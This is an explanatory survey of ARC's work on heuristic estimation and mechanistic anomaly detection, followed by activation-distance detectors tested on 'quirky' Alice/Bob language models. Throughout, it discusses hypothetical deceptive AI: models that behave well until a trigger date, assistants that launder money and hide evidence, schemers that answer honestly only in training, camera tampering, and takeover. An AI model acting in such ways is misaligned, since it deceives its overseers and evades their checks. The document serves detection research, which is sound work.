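$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(aX + bY, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n) = a\,\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n) + b\,\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$$

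If there is a proof that $X$ is never negative, there should also be a matching heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator is given. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ should be the product of their separate estimates.

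In 2022 nobody at ARC knew of an estimator that had all six of these properties. One candidate takes the best proven upper and lower bounds on a quantity and returns their midpoint. This respects proofs but isn't linear. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, and nothing else can be proved about either. The products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ are also each 0 or 1, so the estimator returns ½ for each, and these estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is always 1, so their sum is provably 1, and the estimator returns 1 for it. Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs.

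Neyman continued this work in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), under the name "deductive estimation". Researchers have built many heuristic algorithms for particular problems, but he wanted a single framework that could make estimates from a very large class of arguments.

The list doesn't require every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, although that would be an attractive property. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and we want to estimate their sum. We start at 0, and a proof that $A = 1$ moves the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ both turn out to be $-1$, the sum is $-1$, so a valid proof has moved us further from the truth. Someone could mislead the estimator by choosing only arguments like this. Letting two opponents take turns doesn't always help, because one side may have stronger individual arguments even when the truth lies in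 between. Christiano and colleagues think the problem arises only for badly behaved quantities. They say that if it also affected ordinary ones, it would call the whole project into question.

### Trying to beat sampling

For several years ARC had no clear way to tell whether an estimator was good enough. In 2025 it settled on comparing estimators with sampling. ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

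If we average the outputs of a network $M$ on $k$ random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $k$. With about the same running time, the estimator's squared error therefore has to satisfy

$$\left(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \frac{\text{Var}[M(x)]}{k}$$

The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights, and the estimator has to be "mechanistic", which is roughly what ARC used to call "deductive". "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

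An explanation could simply state the model's average output without explaining how the model produces it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts and chooses the first, called the context, at random. The estimator has to find the average output over the second part for that context, using the same explanation for every context.

ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about $10^{18}$ random samples to observe it. If we know about the three conditions, we can estimate their probabilities separately with a few million runs in total, and multiply the results.

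One of the main reasons for this work is that tests can miss rare outputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then might never trigger the bad behaviour, but examining the model's internals might still reveal that it is possible. Hilton's team has tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on small language models with one to four layers.

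The clearest result so far is for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an improved form of cumulant propagation for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Sampling needs more computation than the new method to reach a given accuracy, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width at fixed depth. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases used less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

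The advantage was larger for rare outputs. With $N$ samples, one can say almost nothing about an event much rarer than one in $N$. ARC's method, using a similar amount of computation, sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ with an error under 30%. In another post, ARC calls its estimator for random networks one of the "crown jewels" of its approach.

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no behaviour that an anomaly detector would need to protect. ARC compares its result for such networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with the harder inductive step still to be done. The method starts by treating the activations as Gaussian, then tracks the simplest deviations from that. Training can make particular higher-order deviations much more important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. ARC thinks some kind of "advice"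 could specify them, and that each step of training could update this advice.

ARC had already met this difficulty in 2025, in a network with one very wide hidden layer whose second set of weights had been trained. ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It proposed supplying a different set of statistics as advice instead, and believed it could learn these during training. It did not yet have an efficient way to turn these statistics into an estimate in every case.

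### Do good explanations exist?

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In his announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that ARC wants to explain how powerful networks behave in training, use the explanations to predict how they will behave elsewhere, and then train models on those predictions. He thinks success depends mainly on whether all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely, and whether people can find them with reasonable effort, which he considers less than 50% likely.

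The argument that explanations exist draws largely on the history of mathematics and physics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic argument for this apparent coincidence. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they relied on their own judgement of what was convincing. Christiano thinks neural networks are much more complex than these examples but not different in kind.

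One objection is that mathematicians may avoid areas where nothing has an explanation. Christiano and colleagues reply that many researchers would find a completely inexplicable pattern extremely interesting, so such patterns would be especially hard to overlook. Their best candidate for a counterexample is the claim that a strong set of mathematical axioms never leads to a contradiction. They can't tell whether this claim has a heuristic explanation, and think they would need a better definition of explanation to find out.

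ARC accepts that some numbers have no reason behind them. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but uses only the first ten, and outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten. ARC would include only one fact in the explanation, that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator would then have to run all 1,024 cases to find the 49%, because there is no further reason for it. Allowing for such cases makes ARC's bet easier to believe but harder to test, because somebody has to decide whether each unexplained fact is due to chance or to structure that nobody has found yet.

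### Can anyone find them cheaply?

Christiano's argument for the bet on compute is also historical. Mathematicians discovered thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and managed to explain them by hand too. Developers now find far more complex behaviour with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, so Christiano hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations as well. ARC imagines an algorithm that runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the network develops. If this took as much compute as the training itself, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

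The evidence from trained networks isn't encouraging so far. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, including one with only 432 parameters. Christiano says that explaining these networks would be a huge milestone, and that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest ones. He doesn't think any other approach to interpretability can either.

When searching for an explanation of limited size, something has to be left out, and the natural choice is whatever doesn't affect the network's performance in training. But if a model behaves well in training while waiting for a chance to misbehave, that choice could also leave out the part that would cause the misbehaviour. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the objection that the search would have to reliably explain this part while ignoring everything else that doesn't affect training performance, and that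 nobody has shown how it could. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied that the answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, or at least much bolder.

This objection matters a great deal for anomaly detection, because if the explanation leaves out a part of the network that affects the output only slightly on trusted inputs, a detector could misclassify that part as ordinary noise. But an explanation of the trusted inputs should leave out a part that does nothing on them, like the screen unit in Jenner's example. So the objection is a bigger problem for ARC's plan to predict bad behaviour than for a method that waits until the behaviour occurs.

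A critic commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* thinks ARC's ideas are good, but would prefer that it take on the smaller task of improving and testing the assumptions researchers make when they analyse a model statistically. This work might produce new anomaly detection methods as a by-product. The person who replied called the comment probably the best critique of ARC's agenda so far.

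Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

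Even a complete explanation would not describe a model's intentions. When a commenter asked what ARC's kind of explanation would reveal about a chess program, Christiano replied that it would never include a statement that the program wasn't trying to win. But it would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game if the program wasn't trying. Similarly, people could ask for the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump if the model starts trying to take over.

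This doesn't work if the model can take over in a way that an investigation would miss, which is the same problem as a theft from the vault that no camera shows. Christiano still thinks that ARC will have to handle such cases by referring to the causes of what people observe, an idea ARC outlined in earlier writing. ARC hasn't developed this part much recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

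## Deciding whether an explanation covers a new input

Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could explain why the SmartVault's predicted videos usually show a diamond, a detector would still have to decide whether that explanation accounts for the diamond in a new video. This is difficult because a large model may have many reasons to predict a diamond, and some may be bad. In ARC's 2022 proposal, Christiano imagines a thousand heuristics that could each explain why an image stays the same over time. He also points out that tampering can have some probability on inputs like those in the trusted set, even if no example there involves it. The best explanation of the model's predictions would then include tampering as well as the honest mechanisms.

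A detector that only checks whether the whole explanation covers a new input would miss that kind of tampering. It has to check whether the good reasons alone cover the input, but nobody can specify which reasons are good.

### Christiano's rule

Christiano starts with a simplified case in which the behaviour has $N$ separate reasons, and only one of them applies to any given input. Reason $k$ produces the behaviour with probability $p_k$. People don't know which reasons are bad. But if they prepare the trusted set carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons account for less than some small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour there. The good reasons must then account for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of it. Christiano calls any set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it accounts for that much:

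$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

Usually many sets meet this condition, and the true set of good reasons is one of them. The detector flags a new input if any plausibly good set doesn't account for it. If every plausibly good set accounts for the input, then so does the true set, and the diamond appears for a good reason. The detector doesn't need to identify the true set, but it will sometimes flag inputs that are fine.

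In a real model, the reasons won't separate this neatly. Christiano therefore replaces sets of reasons with "sub-explanations", which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation $\pi$ and ignore the others. A sub-explanation $\pi'$ is plausibly good if it explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set. Since it may explain only part of the behaviour on a new input $x$, the detector uses the worst case:

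$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{\substack{\pi' \subseteq \pi \\ \pi' \text{ plausibly good}}} \big(\text{share of the behaviour on } x \text{ that } \pi' \text{ explains}\big)$$

Here a low score is suspicious. If the model uses a mechanism that isn't in $\pi$, no sub-explanation covers the input, so the score is close to zero.

### A circuit with two reasons to accept

Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, contains a small circuit that shows what this means. It receives three positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and accepts them if

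$$\max(a,b) = \max(b,c)$$

When the circuit accepts, it is usually because $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$, so both sides equal $b$. It can also accept because $a$ and $c$ happen to match, as in (7, 3, 7), where both sides equal 7.

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each a random whole number from 1 to 10, the circuit accepts 430 of the 1,000 possible triples.

| Reason for accepting | Triples | Share of accepted triples |
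|---|---|---|
| $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$ | 385 | 89.5% |
| $a = c$, and both are larger than $b$ | 45 | 10.5% |

Suppose a match between $a$ and $c$ stands for tampering, and we set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15. A plausibly good set then has to cover at least 85% of the 430 accepted triples, or 366 of them. The usual reason alone covers enough, and so do the two reasons together, but the match alone doesn't. The detector flags (7, 3, 7) because the usual reason is plausibly good and doesn't cover it. It doesn't flag (4, 9, 2) because both plausibly good sets include the usual reason, which covers it.

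The detector got both right using only the fact that matches were rare, with no information that a match was bad. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, a plausibly good set would have to cover 409 triples, which requires both reasons, and the detector would accept (7, 3, 7). So if people underestimate how much tampering got into the trusted set, the detector can miss the same kind of tampering later.

Neyman uses the circuit a little differently. He gives a hypothetical estimator only one argument, a proof that the circuit accepts whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$. The estimate should be 1 for such triples and close to 0 for all others, even if $a$ and $c$ match, because the argument doesn't cover the fact that the circuit also accepts when they match. A large gap between the estimate and the circuit's actual output then shows that the circuit accepted for an unusual reason.

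He suggests doing the same with a financial assistant that earns a reward if it makes a profit and its actions pass a legal compliance check. On the trusted set, it makes money through good trades. If it later launders money and hides the evidence, the reward will still be high. But arguments that explain the reward through good trades should give a low estimate of the reward here, and a detector can flag the difference between the estimate and the actual reward.

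In the circuit example, Neyman has already chosen the argument that describes the usual reason. Christiano's rule is meant for cases where nobody knows which arguments to choose, so it searches over every choice of arguments that explains enough of the trusted behaviour.

### How finely to divide the reasons

The search can make the detector flag ordinary inputs if an explanation consists of many small reasons. For example, we can divide the circuit's usual reason by the value of $b$. Then "$b$ is 10" covers 100 triples, "$b$ is 9" covers 81, "$b$ is 8" covers 64, and so on. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15, a plausibly good set can leave out up to 64 of the 430 triples, so it can leave out "$b$ is 8" or the reason for any one smaller value. The detector therefore wrongly flags every ordinary triple whose $b$ is 8 or less, including (4, 8, 2). These make up 204 of the 385 ordinary triples.

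In an extreme example from Christiano, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the model has a billion equally important kinds of object permanence. The detector can leave out any one of them, so it can't tell "object permanence type 79927168" from tampering. He considers such false positives mild and manageable. One could make $\varepsilon$ smaller, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the various reasons about as often as normal.

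However, $\varepsilon$ can't be smaller than the share of bad reasons. In the circuit, $\varepsilon$ has to stay above 10.5% to catch the matches, and even at 11% the detector wrongly flags 91 ordinary triples. Lowering $\varepsilon$ further would require a cleaner trusted set.

It would be even worse if a sub-explanation could pick individual cases. For example, "the usual reason, except for (4, 9, 2)", combined with the match, covers 429 of the 430 accepted triples. It would therefore be plausibly good, and the detector would flag (4, 9, 2). The same is true for every other triple, so the detector would flag everything. Christiano wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can accept or reject any set of cases. We can require this in the circuit because we wrote down the reasons ourselves. In a neural network, it depends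 on what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) decides an explanation is. In a comment on ARC's proposal, Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the steps that could fail.

In his 2023 interview with Filan, Mark Xu argues that more data can keep false positives down as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a harmless mechanism occurred much more often than once in a million inputs, a trusted set of a million would probably include it. The detector could then flag every mechanism it hadn't seen, and Xu expects a false positive rate of around one in a million.

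That is right for any single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms can together account for most inputs. If there are a billion equally common mechanisms, a million trusted inputs can include at most a thousandth of them. At least 99.9% of new inputs would then use a mechanism absent from the trusted inputs. Xu's argument therefore also requires explanations to group inputs into a manageable number of mechanisms.

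### Could every explanation also cover the theft?

The rule can also miss a theft, if every plausibly good sub-explanation covers it. Ramana Kumar, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that ARC's explanations describe the predictor's weights and activations rather than real diamonds. Some group of circuits might act like a belief in object permanence on the trusted inputs without being one. If a theft activates the same circuits, the explanation still applies even though the diamond is gone.

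Christiano replied that it doesn't matter if some explanations cover both the trusted inputs and the theft, as long as at least one covers the trusted inputs but not the theft, because the detector searches for that kind of explanation. He couldn't construct a case where none exists, and he tentatively thought such a case was impossible.

Vikrant Varma then suggested a model whose deceptive reasoning also affects its output on the trusted set, so that any explanation of that output has to include the deception. Christiano answered that a sub-explanation can still ignore this reasoning. The model always decides to tell the truth on the trusted inputs, so a sub-explanation can replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and explain the outputs equally well. When the model later decides to lie, the constant is wrong and the sub-explanation fails.

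Xu gives a similar example. An AI is trained only up to day 40. Every day it checks whether it has reached day 50, and it behaves well if it hasn't. Any explanation of its good behaviour has to rely on the check always giving the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and a detector can flag this without knowing what the AI will do next.

Kumar also objected that the approach is unfalsifiable. If the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, then the normal explanation fails more or less by definition, so no counterexample is possible. Christiano disagreed, because people could look for a complex tampering plan that training might plausibly produce but that they couldn't distinguish from the normal reason using any heuristic argument. If ARC had a working algorithm, it could also test whether the algorithm finds backdoors. But he admitted that nobody can settle the question confidently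 without a satisfactory definition of a heuristic argument. Without one, the lack of a counterexample isn't strong evidence, since it isn't clear exactly what would count as a counterexample.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suspected a regress, since if we need a second AI to check whether the first is reasoning normally, we may need a third to check the second. Christiano said there isn't supposed to be a second AI. The detector has to find an explanation that covers the trusted set, then a sub-explanation that fails on the new input. Finding them may be hard, but a fixed procedure should be able to verify a candidate efficiently, so it wouldn't matter much what found it.

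Even if two mechanisms are clearly different, it might take too much computation to tell which one produced a given output. Christiano illustrates this with a test for prime numbers, which accepts a number $n$ if $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every $x$, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, by coincidence. A small change to the test quickly separates these numbers from primes, but it could have turned out that no fast method did. Christiano said he knew of no case where two mechanisms are clearly distinct but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. He was very interested in finding one, and had no general argument that none exist.

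### Honest plans that look new

Christiano considers false positives more serious when the AI has to do something new, such as cleverly defending the diamond against a robber when the trusted set contains no robbery attempts. The detector correctly detects that the diamond is safe for a new reason, but the owner only wanted to know whether it is safe.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC employee, gives a stranger example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in his sequence on ARC's plans. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. No trusted example involved nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defence but exclude tampering with the cameras.

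According to Matolcsi, the others at ARC agreed that a detector based only on trusted examples would sometimes flag honest plans like this, but they disagreed about how often. He expected a false alarm whenever the robber used a slightly different drill, while others thought it would take something much more outlandish. He isn't sure the disagreement means anything, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

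Xu hopes that a model can respond to new events with familiar reasoning. He and Filan discuss an AI journalist that has to report on an attempted coup in Russia, when nothing like it appeared in the trusted data. The detector should flag the AI if it invents a story or pretends the coup never happened, but not if it looks at its camera footage and describes what it sees, as it always does. This seems reasonable for a journalist, whose method can stay the same whatever the news is. But a defender often has to invent a new method, and then it is much less clear what has stayed the same.

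The commenter Vaniver argued that these cases are typical of the important ones, because people will want powerful AI to do things that nobody has done before, such as finding a safe cure for a cancer that has none. There are no past cures to compare a new drug with, so the detector can't check whether it works for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear healthy on camera* for the normal reason, but doesn't have to *stay healthy* for the normal reason. A new drug is fine as long as the camera then shows the patient in the usual way and the video isn't faked.

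He also thinks a detector would be useful even if it rejected many new methods. An AI using only familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman and might find solutions that no human could understand. When the aim is to catch a deceptive model, people may be able to respond to a flag by supervising that case more closely. But in ELK the detector has to handle unfamiliar cases itself, because people can't see what happened even if they look. To separate a new drug from a faked video, it has to locate the novelty in the chain of causes.

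### Tracing two sensors to a common cause

ARC's remedy is to add a pressure plate alongside the camera and try to locate the diamond's safety where the causes of both readings meet. Christiano turned this into an extra condition on the ε rule.

Suppose the trusted set also includes some obvious thefts, and the diamond is safe in 90% of the examples. Both sensors give a good reading when it is safe, and neither does when it isn't. Both readings are therefore good 90% of the time, but if the sensors were independent, this would happen only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time. The difference of 0.09 is their covariance, and it exists because both readings depend on whether the diamond is there. Any good explanation of the trusted set has to include this common cause.

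On a new input, the detector again looks for a sub-explanation that covers nearly all of the trusted behaviour, which now includes the agreement between the sensors. This time, the sub-explanation must also account for the camera reading and the plate reading separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector picks the one that explains as little as possible of why the two readings *agree*.

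In the clever defence case, the original rule would let the detector leave out the link from "clever defence" to "diamond safe", because that link never mattered on the trusted set. Neither reading would then have an explanation, and the detector would flag the defence. The new condition requires an explanation for each reading, so the detector must keep the link. It must also keep the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, which the trusted set requires. Together, the two links explain why the readings agree, so the detector accepts the defence.

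If a robber fakes both readings, the sub-explanation can keep the links from the robber to the camera and to the plate, which account for each reading separately. The detector can leave out the robber's role as a common cause of both, because explaining the trusted set doesn't require a common cause of this kind. The agreement between the readings then looks like a coincidence, so the detector flags the plan.

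This only works if the explanation treats the diamond's safety as a separate step, and if a sub-explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor without including the resulting agreement between the sensors. Christiano thought this was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, such as cumulant propagation. Whether it also works for richer explanations depends on how they divide an effect among its causes.

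### Half-finished tampering

Matolcsi describes a later idea, which he thinks grew out of the two-sensor one. It relies on tampering failing in a distinctive way when the AI does only half of it.

An honest plan might lock the door and switch on an alarm. If we remove the step that locks the door, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras still agree because they all show an empty pedestal. A deceptive plan might put a fake picture in front of each of two cameras while the diamond disappears. If we remove one of the fake pictures, one camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. So the detector would use the predictor to find what the cameras would show if only some parts of the plan were carried out, and flag the plan if any of these partial plans led to contradictory pictures.

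This could solve the nanobot problem, because the cameras still agree when a genuine nanobot defence stops halfway. The detector wouldn't have to classify nanobots as a usual or unusual reason.

Checking every subset of a plan's actions would take far too long, since a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. Matolcsi isn't very worried about that, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing subsets. He is more worried about an AI that hires people to do the tampering, or builds another AI to do it. If the request is deleted, nobody touches the cameras, and if it is kept, both cameras get fake pictures, so neither case produces a contradiction.

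As Matolcsi understands it, ARC's answer is to delete parts of the *explanation* for why the plan works, instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would treat the hired people's work on each camera as a separate fact, and deleting one of these facts makes the cameras' pictures contradict each other again. But the explanation of an honest plan also includes facts such as "gravity is constant". Matolcsi has no idea whether the cameras would still agree after deleting that fact, and says he may have misunderstood the proposal.

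Christiano's two-sensor rule is a partial answer because it only allows deletions that leave the trusted behaviour explained. The detector would have to keep gravity, because without it nothing would explain why the diamond normally rests on the pressure plate, but it could delete a fact about the hired people. The rule still requires an explanation detailed enough to include what the hired people would do to each camera, and the model may represent that in a form nobody can read.

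An honest AI can also fail the test if the robber does the tampering. Suppose the robber tries to steal the diamond and put fake pictures in front of both cameras, and the AI protects all three. If the steps that protect the diamond and one of the cameras are deleted, the diamond is gone, the unprotected camera shows a fake picture of it, and the other camera shows an empty pedestal. The detector finds a contradiction and flags the AI, even though it did everything right. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no proposed solution.

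He thinks similar but simpler experiments are very promising, such as randomly deleting or altering parts of the input, or adding noise to an AI's activations to see whether it reveals tampering. These experiments wouldn't need heuristic arguments, so their success wouldn't do much to support ARC's approach.

### Letting a slow model define the anomalies

All of these difficulties involve deciding what should count as an anomaly. ARC often avoids this question by working on an easier problem called safe distillation. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presents safe distillation as a variant of mechanistic anomaly detection for cases with a formal specification of what people want to know.

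Matolcsi explains this with two models that answer yes-or-no questions. $T$ is trusted but very slow, because it works through long chains of written reasoning. $U$ has learned to give the same answers much faster, but may be a schemer that answers honestly only during training. Here, an anomaly is an input on which $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would give. The nanobot defence is not a problem if $T$ would approve of it. The detector has to find anomalies in about the time $U$ takes to answer, so it can't run $T$ and compare answers.

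This isn't obviously impossible. $U$ could solve the same problems as $T$, so the information needed to predict $T$'s answer should be somewhere inside $U$. As Matolcsi remembers it, the vague plan was to find parts of $U$ that play the same role as parts of $T$ and use them to predict $T$'s answer.

He is very pessimistic about this. His example is a neural network that plays chess very well, with the minimax algorithm as the trusted model. Minimax finds the best move by searching the possible continuations of the game, which takes exponential time. The two will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in that search. Models that reason in words are a less extreme case, but $U$ may produce in a single pass what $T$ works out over many pages. If $T$ can also search the web or consult people, any explanation of why $U$ and $T$ agree has to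 include facts about what $T$ can learn from them.

In comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he thinks a good explanation of a chess program should predict how often it will win from a given position, using the rules of chess and the workings of the network, with less computation than playing the games. Nobody would have to match the network to minimax step by step. But he expects such an explanation to be about as hard to find as one for a language model, and ARC can't yet explain much simpler networks.

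Matolcsi concludes that a slow trusted model wouldn't help much, and that ARC would still have to solve the general problem of detecting anomalies from examples. If he is right, this is a problem for the work ARC did while he was there, because he thinks most of it assumed something like a slow trusted model. He is even more worried that nobody knows what any of the planned algorithms would look like.

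ARC has since put mechanistic anomaly detection mostly on hold while it tries to explain why models perform well in the first place. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He thinks it would be valuable because it might distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because someone hacked the cameras. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't begin to explain how it would work or name anyone at ARC who could. Many of his colleagues still believe it is possible.

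## Scoring how far activations lie from trusted examples

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) method needs, so existing detectors use a much cruder approach. They record a model's activations on the trusted inputs, summarise what is typical, and measure how far the activations on a new input lie from that.

These detectors check only whether the activations look normal, which is easier than determining whether the normal reason accounts for the output, as ARC wants to do. They can therefore flag harmless but unfamiliar inputs and miss bad mechanisms that produce ordinary-looking activations. Only experiments can show how often the detectors are right. EleutherAI ran a long series of experiments on language models that it had trained to be wrong in predictable ways.

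### Measuring distance in standard deviations

The simplest detector fits a Gaussian to the trusted activations. It needs their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The score for a new list of activations $x$ is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

With a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the average. With several, it also accounts for which activations normally rise and fall together.

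Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, with a correlation of 0.9. One new input produces the values (2, 2) and another produces (2, −2). Both points are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

$$d(2,2) = \sqrt{\frac{4 + 4 - 7.2}{0.19}} \approx 2.1 \qquad\qquad d(2,-2) = \sqrt{\frac{4 + 4 + 7.2}{0.19}} \approx 8.9$$

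On trusted inputs the two activations are nearly always similar, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. The second input has a difference of 4, or almost nine standard deviations. Neither of its values is unusual by itself, so a detector that checked each activation separately would treat the two inputs alike.

A real model has far more than two activations. Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, represents each piece of text with 4,096 numbers at every layer, so the covariance matrix for one layer has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A trusted set of 1,000 examples can vary in at most 999 directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

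There are several ways round this. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which looks for unsafe text rather than unusual mechanisms, uses Mahalanobis distance as a baseline and adds a constant to the variance in every direction. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ignores the covariances and divides each dimension by its own standard deviation. A shift of 1 then counts as 10 in a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1, and as 0.2 in one with a standard deviation of 5. This "diagonal" version gives (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score, but it is still sensitive to dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, where the paper finds the clearest signs of misbehaviour.

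The same paper scores the change in activations from each layer to the next. It monitors all the layers because a layer that shows signs of a backdoor in one model may not show them in another. The signs appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2.

### Alice, Bob and the first detector

Another way to avoid the problem is to reduce each layer to a single number before fitting the Gaussian. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and two co-authors did this in their 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which also introduced the models that answer truthfully for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob".

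They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately. This produced 96 "quirky" models. Bob's mistakes are meant to be somewhat plausible, so they follow a rule rather than being random. When checking addition, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so he thinks 23 + 45 is 78. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he goes by whether it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Berlin but wrong about New York and Sydney. A good detector should flag even his correct answer about Berlin, because the model used the wrong rule to reach it.

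The detector starts with probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input. Mallen and colleagues trained one probe per layer on Alice's easy questions to predict whether she would call a statement true. For any input, each probe outputs a number, positive if it predicts "true" and negative if it predicts "false". The detector fits a Gaussian to the lists of these numbers from Alice's easy questions, then scores each new input by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from that Gaussian.

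With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It was nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the models clearly behaved differently for the two names. The weakest results were on capital cities, science questions and book authors, where the difference was smaller.

Other results in the same paper suggest why the method worked. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer when the prompt mentioned Bob, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. On a question that Bob gets wrong, the middle and later layers may therefore encode different answers, which they rarely do for Alice. As in the (2, −2) example, this would be an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

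However, some of this success probably came from recognising the names, so the 0.95 is best read as the result of an easier task.

### Measuring effects instead of activations

EleutherAI then used Mistral 7B for the harder version with varied names. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the sixteen Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind. The team dropped the capitals and authors datasets because the model began to overfit before it learned to treat the characters differently.

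The probe-based detector did worse on this version, so the team tried many alternatives. The most direct was to use the activations themselves, taken from the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

The more mechanistic option was attribution patching, which estimates how much a part of the model affects the answer. Let $S$ be the gap between the scores that the model gives to "Yes" and "No". To find out what an attention head contributes to this gap, one could replace its output $o$ with some reference output $o'$, such as its average, then run the rest of the model again. That takes a separate run for every head. Attribution patching uses the gradient of $S$ to estimate all the effects at once:

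$$\Delta S \approx (o' - o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}$$

For example, suppose a head outputs (3, 1) on some input, its average output is (1, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). The estimated change is $-2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times (-2) = -1$, so the head's departure from its average raised the margin for "Yes" by about 1. If the first entry of the gradient were zero, the same unusual output would have no estimated effect. The method assumes that $S$ changes linearly with the output, which is only roughly true.

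A detector can collect one such effect for each head in a layer and look for unusual effects instead of unusual activations. This is closer to the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, because information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. The team also tried a variant, probe shift, which compares an intervention's effect on the final output with its effect on a probe in an intermediate layer.

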